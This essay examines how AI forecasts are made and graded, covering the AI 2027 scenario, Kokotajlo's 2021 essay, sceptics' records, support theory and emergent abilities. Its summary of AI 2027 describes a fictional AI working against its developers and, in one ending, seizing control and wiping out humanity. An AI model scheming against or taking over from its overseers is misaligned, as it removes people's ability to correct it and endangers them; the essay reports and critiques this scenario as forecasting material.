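A forecast such as "a 50% chance of AGI by 2030" leaves out the steps along the way. A scenario, which is a dated story of how events might unfold, has to include them: who builds the system, how much computing power it takes, what rivals do and how governments react. Because the steps have dates, readers can check them one by one, starting long before the story ends.

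Daniel Kokotajlo wrote one well-known AI scenario alone and led the writing of another. He starts from the present, writes down his best guess about the next year, then treats that guess as history and moves on to the year after. He told Collier (2026), in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, that the exercise can change his mind, because sometimes a possibility he had dismissed turns out to need only ordinary steps, and sometimes the story has plot holes he can't fix.

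His co-authors found such a hole while writing *AI 2027*. One of them, Eli Lifland, said in *50*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), that they spent a while on a happy ending in which making AI safe takes far more than a two- or three-month slowdown, but they couldn't find political assumptions that made it believable. Agreeing on a probability of success would not have shown them this problem.

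### Every detail costs probability

If ten details of a story are each 80% likely and independent, all ten come true only 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11% of the time. Events in a story usually depend on one another, but the chance is still 11% if each event is 80% likely once all the earlier ones have happened. It is much higher only if the later events follow almost automatically from the earlier ones.

Readers tend instead to find a detailed story more convincing. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on people attending a forecasting conference, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and gave an average of 0.14%. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would also suspend relations, and gave an average of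 0.47%. These averages are inconsistent, because every future with both events includes a suspension. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made it easier to picture.

*AI 2027* includes many details that its writers knew were unlikely. They had to give their fictional AI specific goals, for example, and Lifland recalls thinking the ones they chose were perhaps 10% or 20% likely. On that estimate, the complete story has less than a 20% chance of coming true. AI kills almost everyone in the ending they considered more likely, yet Lifland thinks the chance that an AI with goals opposed to people's would kill all humans is less than 50%.

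Choosing the most likely event at every step causes the opposite problem. Lifland's example is a drastic event with a 3% chance of happening each month. A writer who always picks the more likely outcome will never include it, although the chance of at least one such event in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. He thinks the team should probably have included more surprises, even though critics would have mocked each one.

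A list of separate predictions avoids the need to multiply their probabilities together. In January 2026, on Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra named five tasks that AI would probably be able to do by the end of the year and five that it probably wouldn't. She was about 80% sure of each prediction and expected to get four out of five right in each group. If the predictions were independent, her chance of getting all five right in one group was only 33%, but her forecast didn't depend on that. By August, Planned Obsolescence reported that AI models had finished two Pokémon games, one of the tasks she expected them to manage. She also expected AI to fail at writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal, but OpenAI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem went beyond that in September. Unlike a story, her list can be scored for calibration, but it doesn't explain how one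 event leads to another.

### The pace of AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which sells its first clumsy AI agents in 2025 and uses AI to speed up its own research in 2026. In early 2027 its AI is close to taking over all coding, and China steals the model. The AI then does more and more of the research that improves it, and staff find signs that it is working against them. A committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they keep racing, and the AI improves itself into a superintelligence by the end of 2027, takes control and wipes out humanity in 2030. In the other they slow down, and people stay in charge.

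*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) compares the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each measurable prediction, it estimates a "pace of progress", where 1 means that progress is on the scenario's schedule and 0.5 means that it is half as fast.

A simple way to measure pace is to divide the scenario time that has passed by the calendar time that has passed. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out. The scenario's leading company reached $500 billion about two months later, in June 2025, but OpenAI took about six months, until October, so the pace was roughly a third. For a benchmark score, the pace is the actual gain divided by the predicted gain. On SWE-bench Verified, which tests the ability to fix real software bugs, the scenario predicted a rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best actual score was 74.5%, a gain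 of 2.5 points instead of 13, or a pace of about 0.2.

| Prediction | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over US rivals, late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
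| China combines its AI projects into one | mid-2026 | no sign of it by August 2026 |

The companies' total computing power was mostly on schedule, though Lifland and Kokotajlo thought that nobody had yet done a training run much larger than the one for GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. They scored progress on time horizons at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run of their statistical model in which coding is automated in March 2027, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had originally published, which contained an error.

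The lowest score, 17%, was for how much AI was speeding up software research. On the blog Second Thoughts, one of the scenario's authors explained that the score was low mostly because the team had revised its starting estimate. They now believed AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had assumed, so their estimate for the end of the year was about the same as their original estimate for the scenario's start. The low score therefore doesn't show that the speed-up was growing at a sixth of the expected rate. The same author also corrected a reader who had taken an 80% score as the pace of revenue, when it averaged revenue, which was ahead of the scenario, with company valuations, which were behind.

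The headline figure has a similar problem, because it depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the 15 individual predictions were about compute, according to a footnote in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Suppose those seven are exactly on schedule and the other eight, two in each of four categories, run at half speed. The average of the 15 items is 0.73, but the average of the five categories is 0.6. In the actual grading, averaging by item gave 75%, with a median of 84%, and averaging by category gave 58% to 66%. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged by category and reported "roughly 65%", arguing that the compute predictions are less informative because the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of compute makes a model.

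In the scenario, AI takes a year to go from automating coding to superintelligence. At 65% of the scenario's speed, that transition would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in compute and research staff, it would run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to about 75% of the predicted pace. In August it gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on the measures and the averaging method. It had also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow, and the late-2025 compute figures, which had been mostly on schedule. Part of the increase may therefore come from the change in which predictions were counted. The least accurate remaining prediction was that public concern about AI would rise, since the survey the project used showed no increase.

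Then, in November, Lifland and colleagues concluded from METR's estimate for Anthropic that AI was accelerating research five months ahead of the scenario. In nine months, AI's contribution to research had gone from one of the most delayed parts of the scenario to early, partly because the evidence had changed. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* found the reverse for everyday work. From June to October 2026, the length of research task that OpenAI's agents completed with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than in *AI 2027*. A single pace can't describe both findings, and it works as a forecast only if the whole scenario is running late by the same amount. A world with faster research, closer rivals and less public concern differs from the scenario in more than its timing.

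### Who did the grading

Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work, but they were mostly not generous with the numbers. They preferred the less flattering average, and they compared the software speed-up with their old estimates instead of revising the starting point. An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, was more generous. It counted the 82% that Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025 as a near hit, three points short and a month late. It also credited the earlier Opus 4.1 with 80%, where Lifland and Kokotajlo had used 74.5%. The higher figures probably come from runs with extra computing power.

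The verbal predictions left Lifland and Kokotajlo more room for judgment. *AI 2027* predicted that coding AIs in 2025 would "function more like employees", taking instructions through office chat programs and sometimes saving people days of work. Lifland and Kokotajlo called this "fairly accurate", but noted that few people gave instructions that way. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an independent scorecard, marked a similar prediction by OpenAI's Sam Altman, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, as a miss. Some other predictions in *AI 2027* were too easy to count as successes. Lifland and Kokotajlo admit that its description of how companies train models to follow written principles was already true when they published it.

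### The most likely year or the middle one

A story can give only one date for each event, so its writers have to choose one point in their probability distribution. When the team began writing in early 2024, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication his median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031, but moving every event would have meant rewriting a nearly finished draft. They kept 2027 because they all still thought it was the most likely year or close to it.

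Some readers thought this was misleading and would have set the story in 2029 or 2030, between the two medians. Others saw no problem with any plausible year as long as the authors were open about the choice. The authors disclosed it in a footnote, but the year was in the title. Lifland told Filan that the name made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. In November 2025 the team added a clarifying note to the scenario's opening page.

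The choice also affects what the grades mean. In the story, AI overtakes the best human experts about 30 months after publication. Kokotajlo's median of 2028 implied a wait of about 39 months, or 77% of the story's pace, and Lifland's implied about 75 months, or 40%. A pace of 65% to 75% was therefore slow compared with the story, but it was only slightly slower than Kokotajlo expected at the time and faster than Lifland expected.

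### What Kokotajlo wrote in 2021

Much of the interest in *AI 2027* came from the success of an earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", which Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. It covers each year from 2022 to 2026. Jonny Spicer graded the first three years in *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025).

| Year in the story | Predictions | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
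|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |
| All | 35 | 19 | 9 | 7 |

The share of predictions that were entirely right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as expected when each year's predictions build on guesses about the year before. The predictions average 1.3 on a scale that gives two points for a right answer and one for a partly right one. Isaac Asimov's predictions averaged 0.82 on the same scale in an earlier study, though he was looking 36 years ahead on average. Spicer also rated how hard each prediction was, and every clearly wrong one was at least speculative, not something experts already agreed on.

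These grades are rough. Spicer spent about an hour on them, relied mostly on intuition, and changed several after showing them to Lifland, who was by then working with Kokotajlo. When he had a language model without web access grade the same text, its grades differed from his by an average of 0.75 on a scale of 0 to 2. It also found two predictions he had overlooked. A story has no definite number of predictions, so the percentage depends on how the grader divides it up.

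The technical forecasts were nonetheless impressive. Kokotajlo wrote that text-predicting programs would become chatbots, then write notes to themselves before answering, then work as teams of agents, and he got the years about right. He expected the largest training run of 2024 to use 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and Grok-2, trained that year, used about 3 × 10²⁵. He told Collier that he had asked what the obvious next step was once each technique existed, and that he was lucky with the exact years.

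He also made technical mistakes. He expected the excitement about chatbots to fade in 2024 and new chip factories to end the shortage of AI chips, and neither happened. He thought companies would turn chatbots into agents by training them on games such as Diplomacy, but they used coding, mathematics and web research instead. He predicted that AI assistants would play video games with their users, and later realised he hadn't worked out how much compute a model would need to process the images.

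His political and cultural forecasts were less accurate. AI propaganda did not spread on the scale he feared, and the internet did not split into separate systems for different ideological groups. He predicted that American limits on chip exports to China would come in 2024, but they came in 2022. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, still summed up the essay in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* with "He got it all right", before listing exceptions.

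People remember this essay partly because so much of it came true, so it can't show how accurate such stories usually are. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted AGI by 2027 in *Situational Awareness* (2024). *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) rates three of his major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The wrong one was that freely downloadable models would fall away. This was another forecast about competition and policy as much as technology.

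### When politics decides the outcome

In *AI 2027*, too, the clearest miss so far is the prediction that the Chinese government would take over the country's AI companies, while the technical predictions are roughly on track. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues from these two records that the best AI forecasters are losing their advantage ("alpha" is investors' term for an edge over the market). They did well by trusting straight lines on logarithmic graphs when the result sounded like science fiction. But such graphs can't show whether China and the United States will negotiate over AI, whom voters will blame for lost jobs, or who will influence the American president, and Nardo expects such questions to matter more and more.

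As evidence, Nardo compares the two scenarios. Kokotajlo wrote the first alone in a weekend and told one story reaching five years ahead. The second took a team many months and looked only about two years ahead, yet it had two endings, which differ in whether people decide to slow down. In August the AI Futures Project made its dates conditional on development going as fast as technically possible, which takes politics out of the forecast.

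Kokotajlo explains the lost precision differently. He told Collier that *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological transitions, including AI that improves itself. That alone would make it harder to write a single story. Lifland also gave more practical reasons for the second ending, such as keeping readers from thinking the team was surer of disaster than it was.

The comparison of track records is also weak evidence, since it rests mostly on one man's two scenarios, and some of his misses, such as the chip factories, had little to do with politics. Still, Spicer independently noticed the same pattern in 2025, and the team's trouble writing a believable political route to safety also fits it. If Nardo is right, forecasters who are good at geopolitics may become more useful again, though their skill is in predicting events that resemble past ones.

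### Grading the sceptics

On 1 January 2018 the roboticist Rodney Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050. He labelled events "no earlier than" a year, "by" a year, or "not in my lifetime". He predicted that a widely recognised "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning would appear between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody was already working on it. He later counted large language models as that thing. His timing was good, but he graded himself generously, because language models are a form of deep learning. He also predicted that by 2020 the press would be writing that the era of deep learning was over. Such stories did appear, but GPT-3, another deep-learning model, came out in 2020.

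Most of his robot forecasts are safer. He wrote that a robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog would arrive no earlier than 2048. Only an earlier arrival can prove that wrong, and the forecast counts as correct so far each year that no such robot appears. Like the "no change" rule on questions about war, such forecasts are often right but show little insight into when things do change.

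Gary Marcus has made claims that are easier to test. His *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* reprints a list from summer 2025 of reasons why AGI within two to three years failed "the sniff test". He was hard-pressed to find any area where language models acted without human intervention, and he saw no evidence that they could outcompete scientists and engineers except in menial work, "like autocomplete for coding". Both claims have held up poorly. Agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, and OpenAI's models solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics about a year after he wrote.

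His forecast is still open. He wrote that expecting all the weaknesses on his list to disappear within 24 to 36 months "beggars belief", and that period ends between mid-2027 and mid-2028. If each of the ten weaknesses has an independent 80% chance of being fixed in time, there is an 89% chance that at least one will remain. METR's finding that models are still weak at open-ended judgement suggests that this might be one of them. But an AI could automate most research despite a few of these weaknesses, so Marcus could be right about his list and still be wrong about the more important question of research automation.

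*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), which argues against *AI 2027*, makes riskier claims, such as that AI will not substantially speed up software projects or outperform most programmers. Its author estimated that AI had raised their own productivity by less than 25%. METR's study of coding speed-ups fits that estimate, but the far larger gains that Anthropic's employees reported do not.

In 2023 the blogger Jessica Taylor posed a word puzzle with exact rules about repetition and guessed that in 2025 AI would still fail at something similar that people find easy. In *2025 in AI predictions* she marked the guess as false and wrote that she had underestimated language models, especially the effect of reasoning.

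Enthusiasts have also made forecasts that failed. Of the five forecasts that AI Forecast Ledger had settled by September 2026, only one came true, which predicted a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The misses include Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 remark that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. The site graded it on employment, and the number of American radiologists grew from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. But Hinton's remark was about ability, which would need a different test. The site picks the "loudest" predictions, so its 20% hit rate describes attention-seeking forecasts better than typical ones.

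### Forecasts that change what happens

Forecasts about AI can affect what they predict, because they reach the people who build and regulate it. Marcus accuses those who warned of imminent AGI of speeding up the race they wanted to stop. In his view, they gave AI companies free publicity and led the White House to see language models as vital to the nation's survival. He connects this to the dispute in which Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its AI for mass surveillance or fully autonomous drones, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, turned to OpenAI. He also worries that people will ignore the warnings when real AGI arrives.

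He offers a plausible sequence but little evidence of cause, and he writes only that the hype was "perhaps in part" responsible. The forecasters were not the only source of the idea. *AI 2027* notes in its introduction that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and companies with products to sell had more influence on governments than a small group of forecasters.

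*AI 2027* also insists that its scenario is not a recommendation and that it aimed only at accuracy. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* argues that people broadly receive it as a recommendation anyway. A story in which China steals the leading model and the race tightens could well persuade an official to race harder. Lifland believes the scenario's effect was good on balance, because many people who now work on AI safety started with a clearer picture of the danger, but nobody has measured either effect.

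Influence also makes accuracy hard to define. Suppose the chance of a reckless race is 60% if forecasters keep quiet, and each percentage point they announce lowers it by half a point because people are alarmed. Announcing 60% would then be wrong, because it would reduce the real chance to 30%. The only accurate announcement is 40%, because 60 − 0.5 × 40 = 40. If Marcus is right, announcements raise the chance instead. If it starts at 30% and rises by 0.4 points for every point announced, the accurate figure is 50%. Forecasters would need to know the size and direction of their own influence to find the accurate figure.

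A forecast that succeeds as a warning will therefore look wrong. The AI Futures Project partly solves this by making its forecast conditional on development going as fast as possible, so it no longer applies if governments or companies deliberately slow down. TheZvi also notes that a deliberate slowdown would lengthen timelines. But someone then has to decide how much of a slowdown is enough to void the forecast, and forecasters whose dates pass without superintelligence will have a strong incentive to say one happened.

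## Outcomes that forecasters failed to imagine

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted many of the technical developments up to 2026 by asking what the obvious next step was for each new technique. This method fails if the forecaster sees the next step but refuses to believe in it, or if the step depends on something nobody has discovered yet. Arthur C. Clarke described both failures in his 1962 book *Profiles of the Future*.

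A failure of nerve happens when a forecaster has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (Clarke, 1962), a blog's republication of Clarke's chapter on the subject, includes the example of the American astronomer Simon Newcomb. Newcomb wrote that no combination of known materials, machines and forces could carry people long distances through the air, although the basic facts of aeronautics were already in print and the Wright brothers were mounting a petrol engine on wings at about the same time. When he heard that they had flown, he replied that no aeroplane could carry a passenger as well as a pilot.

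In 1941 the Canadian astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to bring one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the correct figure at roughly one ton. Campbell's mathematics was sound, but he assumed a wasteful path and such weak acceleration that the rocket burned most of its fuel fighting gravity. A rocket's take-off weight grows exponentially with the change of speed it needs, so an exponent about 2.8 times too large was enough to produce his millionfold error, ignoring the weight of tanks and engines. Robert Goddard had published the right approach years earlier.

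A failure of imagination is more forgivable. Clarke (1962) described it as reasoning correctly from the available facts without allowing for important facts that nobody has discovered. In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. The spectroscope, which identifies elements from their light, soon proved him wrong. Ernest Rutherford, who did more than anyone to explain the structure of the atom, mocked people who hoped to harness its energy. He had not considered that someone might find a nuclear reaction that releases more energy than it takes to start. Uranium fission was such a reaction, and the first chain reaction began in Chicago five years after he died.

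Clarke sometimes used "failure of imagination" more loosely. In an article from about 1970, he applied it to the chief engineer of the British post office, who had said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The telephone already existed, so the engineer had the scientific facts he needed, but he failed to see what people would do with it. Forecasts of AI can fail in the same way when people know that a technique works but don't picture what happens when companies use it on a huge scale.

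### The trouble with lists of wrong sceptics

All these examples are of sceptics who turned out to be wrong, so they are weak evidence about sceptics in general. If experts called a thousand proposals impossible and were right about 950, the other fifty could still fill a book. Clarke's First Law holds that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something impossible is "very probably wrong", but Clarke's examples can't support that because he did not count the times when such scientists were right.

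Clarke also thought that too much imagination was much rarer than too little. The history of AI doesn't support this, since Simon, Good, Rosenblatt and Clarke himself all expected too much too soon. In the article that mentions the messenger boys, Clarke wrote that ultra-intelligent machines would "probably" arrive by 2001. He correctly predicted that homes would have a screen, camera and keyboard for exchanging information, but he expected this within ten years, which was decades too early. He also expected specially bred animals, perhaps based on the chimpanzee, to be doing housework by 2001.

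He also wrote that people will achieve anything theoretically possible if they want it enough. This rule can't be proved wrong, because whenever people haven't achieved something, someone can say they didn't want it enough.

The distinction between failures of nerve and failures of imagination is still useful, because it doesn't depend on how often sceptics are wrong. A reader in 1941 could have found Campbell's mistake by comparing his assumptions with Goddard's paper. Nobody could have found Rutherford's mistake that way in the early 1930s, because no one had yet published the fact he needed. Forecasters can catch a failure of nerve in advance by asking which obstacle the sceptic has in mind and whether anyone has already published a way around it.

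### Why unlisted outcomes get too little probability

Psychologists have measured how badly people allow for possibilities they aren't shown. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) used a fault tree, a diagram that sorted the reasons a car might fail to start into six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, and a seventh called "all other problems". One group of students saw the full tree, while two other groups saw trees with three of the named branches missing. All of them estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch they could see. The instructions warned them that the named branches probably didn't cover everything.

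Removing a branch does not make its failures rarer, so the share for "all other problems" should have risen by the amount the first group had assigned to the missing branches. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), a later account, gives the averages.

| Who answered | Branches removed | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" after removal | Consistent answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
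| Students | starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students | battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Car mechanics | starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

In the first comparison, only 16% of the missing probability moved to "other". The rest went to the branches that people could still see, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. The mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience, did better than the students and moved 41%, but the two groups of mechanics had only 13 and 16 members.

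Some of this may be reasonable, because someone who sees an official-looking diagram may assume that its makers included the most important causes. In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) called this explanation credibility. They tested it against availability, meaning that people give too little weight to causes that don't come to mind, and ambiguity about which branch a cause belongs to.

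Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description A has a certain amount of support, s(A), which is how strong the evidence for it feels. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

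People usually find less support for a broad category than for its parts added together, so they judge "death by accident" less likely than "death by traffic accident, drowning, electrocution or any other accident".

Suppose a forecaster of AI progress gives a support of 3 to "the current trend continues" and, when asked about each separately, a support of 1 to each of four alternatives: a better training method, a shortage of chips, strict regulation and a war. The trend's probability is its share of the total support, which is 3/7, or 43%. If the question groups the four alternatives as "something else", their joint support might be only 2. The trend's probability would then rise to 3/5, or 60%, although the forecaster has learned nothing new about the trend.

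Doctors make the same mistake about patients. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford a description of a young woman with pain in the lower right of her abdomen. Half of them estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave the last of these 50% on average. The other half saw a longer list that also named appendicitis and two other illnesses. They gave a total of 69% to these three and "none of the above", which together cover the same cases as the first group's "none of the above". The estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% in the first group and 16% in the second.

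In another of their experiments, 52 physicians in Tel Aviv read about a man with a heart attack, and each estimated the probability of one of four outcomes, from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. Only one of the four could happen, but the average probabilities added up to 164%. When medical students judged just "survive" or "die", the two averages added up to 99%, so people underrate alternatives that nobody spells out rather than overrating whatever they are asked about. The wording also affected which tests students recommended. For a patient with a headache, 32% recommended a brain scan after reading a list of five possible diagnoses, compared with 20% when the text named only sinusitis.

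*Auditor Probability Judgments* (2003) found the effect in experienced auditors at large accounting firms, who judged a hypothesis more than twice as likely when it was split into four. But a longer list does not always give a better estimate, because naming a possibility makes it seem more likely whether or not a higher estimate is warranted. The Tel Aviv physicians overestimated the probability of every outcome compared with the medical literature. Slovic and colleagues describe an engineer who lists the unlikely ways that buried nuclear waste could leak and leaves the audience more worried.

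Experience can also limit which outcomes people imagine. People who live on flood plains tend to treat the worst recent flood as the worst possible one, according to research that Slovic and colleagues cite. Similarly, the forecasters who almost ruled out a MATH score above 20% in 2022 had seen only slow progress on that benchmark.

### When more of the same becomes something different

Clarke imagined telling a scientist of the 1890s that two pieces of uranium 235 do nothing when kept apart but release as much energy as ten thousand tons of coal when brought together quickly. The scientist would have called it magic, because nothing in the behaviour of one small piece suggests what a larger amount will do.

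Jacob Steinhardt, who commissioned the MATH forecasts, used uranium to make the same point about neural networks in a 2022 series of blog posts. The series, "More Is Different for AI", took its title from a 1972 essay by the physicist Philip Anderson. Steinhardt argued that large increases in quantity often change how a system behaves, and that forecasters should expect this in machine learning. One of his examples was in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a new task from a few examples in the text it reads. Nobody had designed models to do this, and the ability became useful only as models grew. He concluded that trend lines alone would miss such changes, and that thought experiments about very capable future systems deserved more weight than most engineers gave them.

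Later in 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues, mostly at Google, collected examples of what they called emergent abilities. These were abilities that larger models had and smaller ones lacked, so they could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters, and then improved sharply.

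Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford argued in 2023 that many apparent jumps in language models' abilities came from the way researchers scored the answers. If a model gets each digit of an L-digit answer right with probability p, and the errors are independent, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^L. That probability can seem to jump suddenly even when p rises smoothly.

| Chance of getting each step right | Whole answer right, 5 steps | Whole answer right, 100 steps |
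|---|---|---|
| 80% | 33% | almost 0% |
| 95% | 77% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 90% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly. They also found that more than 92% of the emergent abilities on a large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit.

Their reply shows that forecasters could have seen some jumps coming by measuring p. The jumps still matter, because someone who needs a correct sum or a working program gets little from one that is nearly right. In the last column of the table, raising a model's success rate on each step from 95% to 99.9% takes it from useless to fairly reliable. A forecaster who tracks only finished tasks sees no progress for years, even as p rises.

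Later research supported parts of both views. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues reported that on some tasks, models did no better than chance until their training loss fell below a certain value, even when scoring gave partial credit. That year Charlie Snell and colleagues trained small models further on a particular task and used the results to predict when larger models would manage it without the extra training. In some cases, this worked for models with up to four times as much training compute. Training compute has recently grown fivefold a year, so this would give about ten months' warning.

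Researchers can only test tasks they have thought of. The journalist Robert Wright interviewed Geoffrey Hinton in 1983, when few people took neural networks seriously. In *I interviewed the 'Godfather of AI' in 1983*, Wright (2026) recalls assuming that people would have to build the meanings of words into a machine. Language models instead learned the meanings while being trained to predict text, and Wright doubts that even Hinton fully foresaw this. Wright also says that writing computer code and reasoning step by step began as by-products of training, which engineers developed only after noticing them.

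Wright's other example, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking, is weaker. He cites the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who found that GPT-3 answered 40% of a set of standard test questions correctly and GPT-4 answered 95%. The psychologist Tomer Ullman soon showed that small changes to such questions made GPT-3.5 fail, so some of the early success may have come from familiar wording.

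### Waiting for an alarm

If an important ability can appear with little warning, people who wait for a clear sign may wait too long. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2017 essay "There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence". He cited a 1968 experiment by the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley, in which smoke entered a room while students completed a questionnaire. Among students who were alone, 75% reported the smoke, compared with 38% of groups of three students and 10% of students seated with two actors who ignored it. Yudkowsky thought that a fire alarm works mainly by making it socially acceptable to leave the room. He argued that AI would never produce such a signal, so most people would keep thinking AGI was decades away until it was very close.

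He also pointed out that even inventors may not know how close they are to success. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for another fifty years, but the brothers flew two years later. In 1939, Enrico Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction in uranium about a 10% chance, three years before he built a working reactor in Chicago. Like Clarke's list, these examples are selected, and plenty of inventors who thought success was far away were right.

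In a 2021 reply, Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, doubted that fire alarms work mainly by sparing people embarrassment, since they also give evidence of a fire and make an unbearable noise. She also argued that AI is not a special case, because people act on many dangers without any equivalent of an alarm, and that groups can learn to take smoke seriously.

The evidence since then is mixed. ChatGPT worked a little like an alarm, because in the next survey researchers moved their forecast for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) thirteen years earlier. But the new date, 2047, was still more than two decades away.

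In *The AI people have been right a lot*, the journalist Dylan Matthews recalls going to a conference in 2015 and writing an article that dismissed its focus on the risks of AI. He had assumed that if the subject mattered so much, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings and insurers would be preparing. He also distrusted any argument that needed many leaps of imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart people.

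Matthews now gives much more weight to the people he met there. He admits this is a blunt rule and cites the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists whose speculation went badly wrong. Anyone who picks a group to trust after it has been right faces the same selection problem Clarke did. Matthews also now works for a funder whose people belong to that community. His account is more useful as a description of the mistake than as a guide to whom to trust, because his reasons for doubt in 2015 had little to do with how neural networks worked.

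### Mathematics: nerve or imagination?

In December 2024, the median AI researcher in the AI Impacts survey expected AI to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize ones around 2054. The previous year's survey had implied about 2050, so the forecast moved later even though, during 2024, a Google DeepMind system had reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad and OpenAI had released the first reasoning model. If the chance of success were the same every year, a median of 2054 would imply about a 4% chance of success by September 2026, when OpenAI published its computer-checked proof.

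The proof shows that a smooth outside force can make speeds become infinite in the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. According to the news site Live Science, about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours, or a century of continuous work by one agent. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI adopted his method after hearing about his unpublished work with a researcher at Anthropic. OpenAI denies this. The dispute affects how much of the insight can be credited to OpenAI's model, but it matters less for the forecasts, because by October, as Todd notes, AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

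Todd gave two reasons for his estimate of 7% by December 2027. He did not expect AI to master FrontierMath so fast, and he thought there might be a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The first was mostly a failure of nerve, because he drew too weak a conclusion from the evidence he had. When he made the forecast in August 2025, AI had already reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad, and FrontierMath scores were rising fast.

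The gap between known and new problems is harder to classify. No published result in 2025 showed how wide it was, so forecasters had to guess, and it might reasonably have been wide. But they could have asked how anyone might get around it. One way was to run thousands of agents and use a proof checker to reject the wrong answers. Both parts were public knowledge. DeepMind's 2024 system wrote its proofs in the proof-checking language Lean, and companies were already running many copies of a model at once. Like the post office engineer, people knew that the technique existed but did not picture it on a large scale.

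The survey respondents probably failed in both ways, and Todd's error was mostly a failure of nerve. A failure of imagination in Comte's sense would have needed an undiscovered fact, and nothing public about the September proof suggests that it depended on one. Support theory may also explain part of the error. Someone who hears "AI solves a Millennium problem" may picture a single machine thinking like a great mathematician and give little probability to the other routes. Nobody has tested this on the survey's respondents.

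The result favours a forecaster who said 30% over one who said 7% by a factor of about four. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who predicted it. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Like Kokotajlo's 2021 essay, Schmidt's forecast stands out partly because it came true.

### Obstacles that nobody listed

Forecasters can also fail to imagine what will hold a technology back. In the fault-tree research, people who saw a tree with missing branches gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start. Similarly, someone who can name only two of the obstacles to a new technology will tend to expect it soon.

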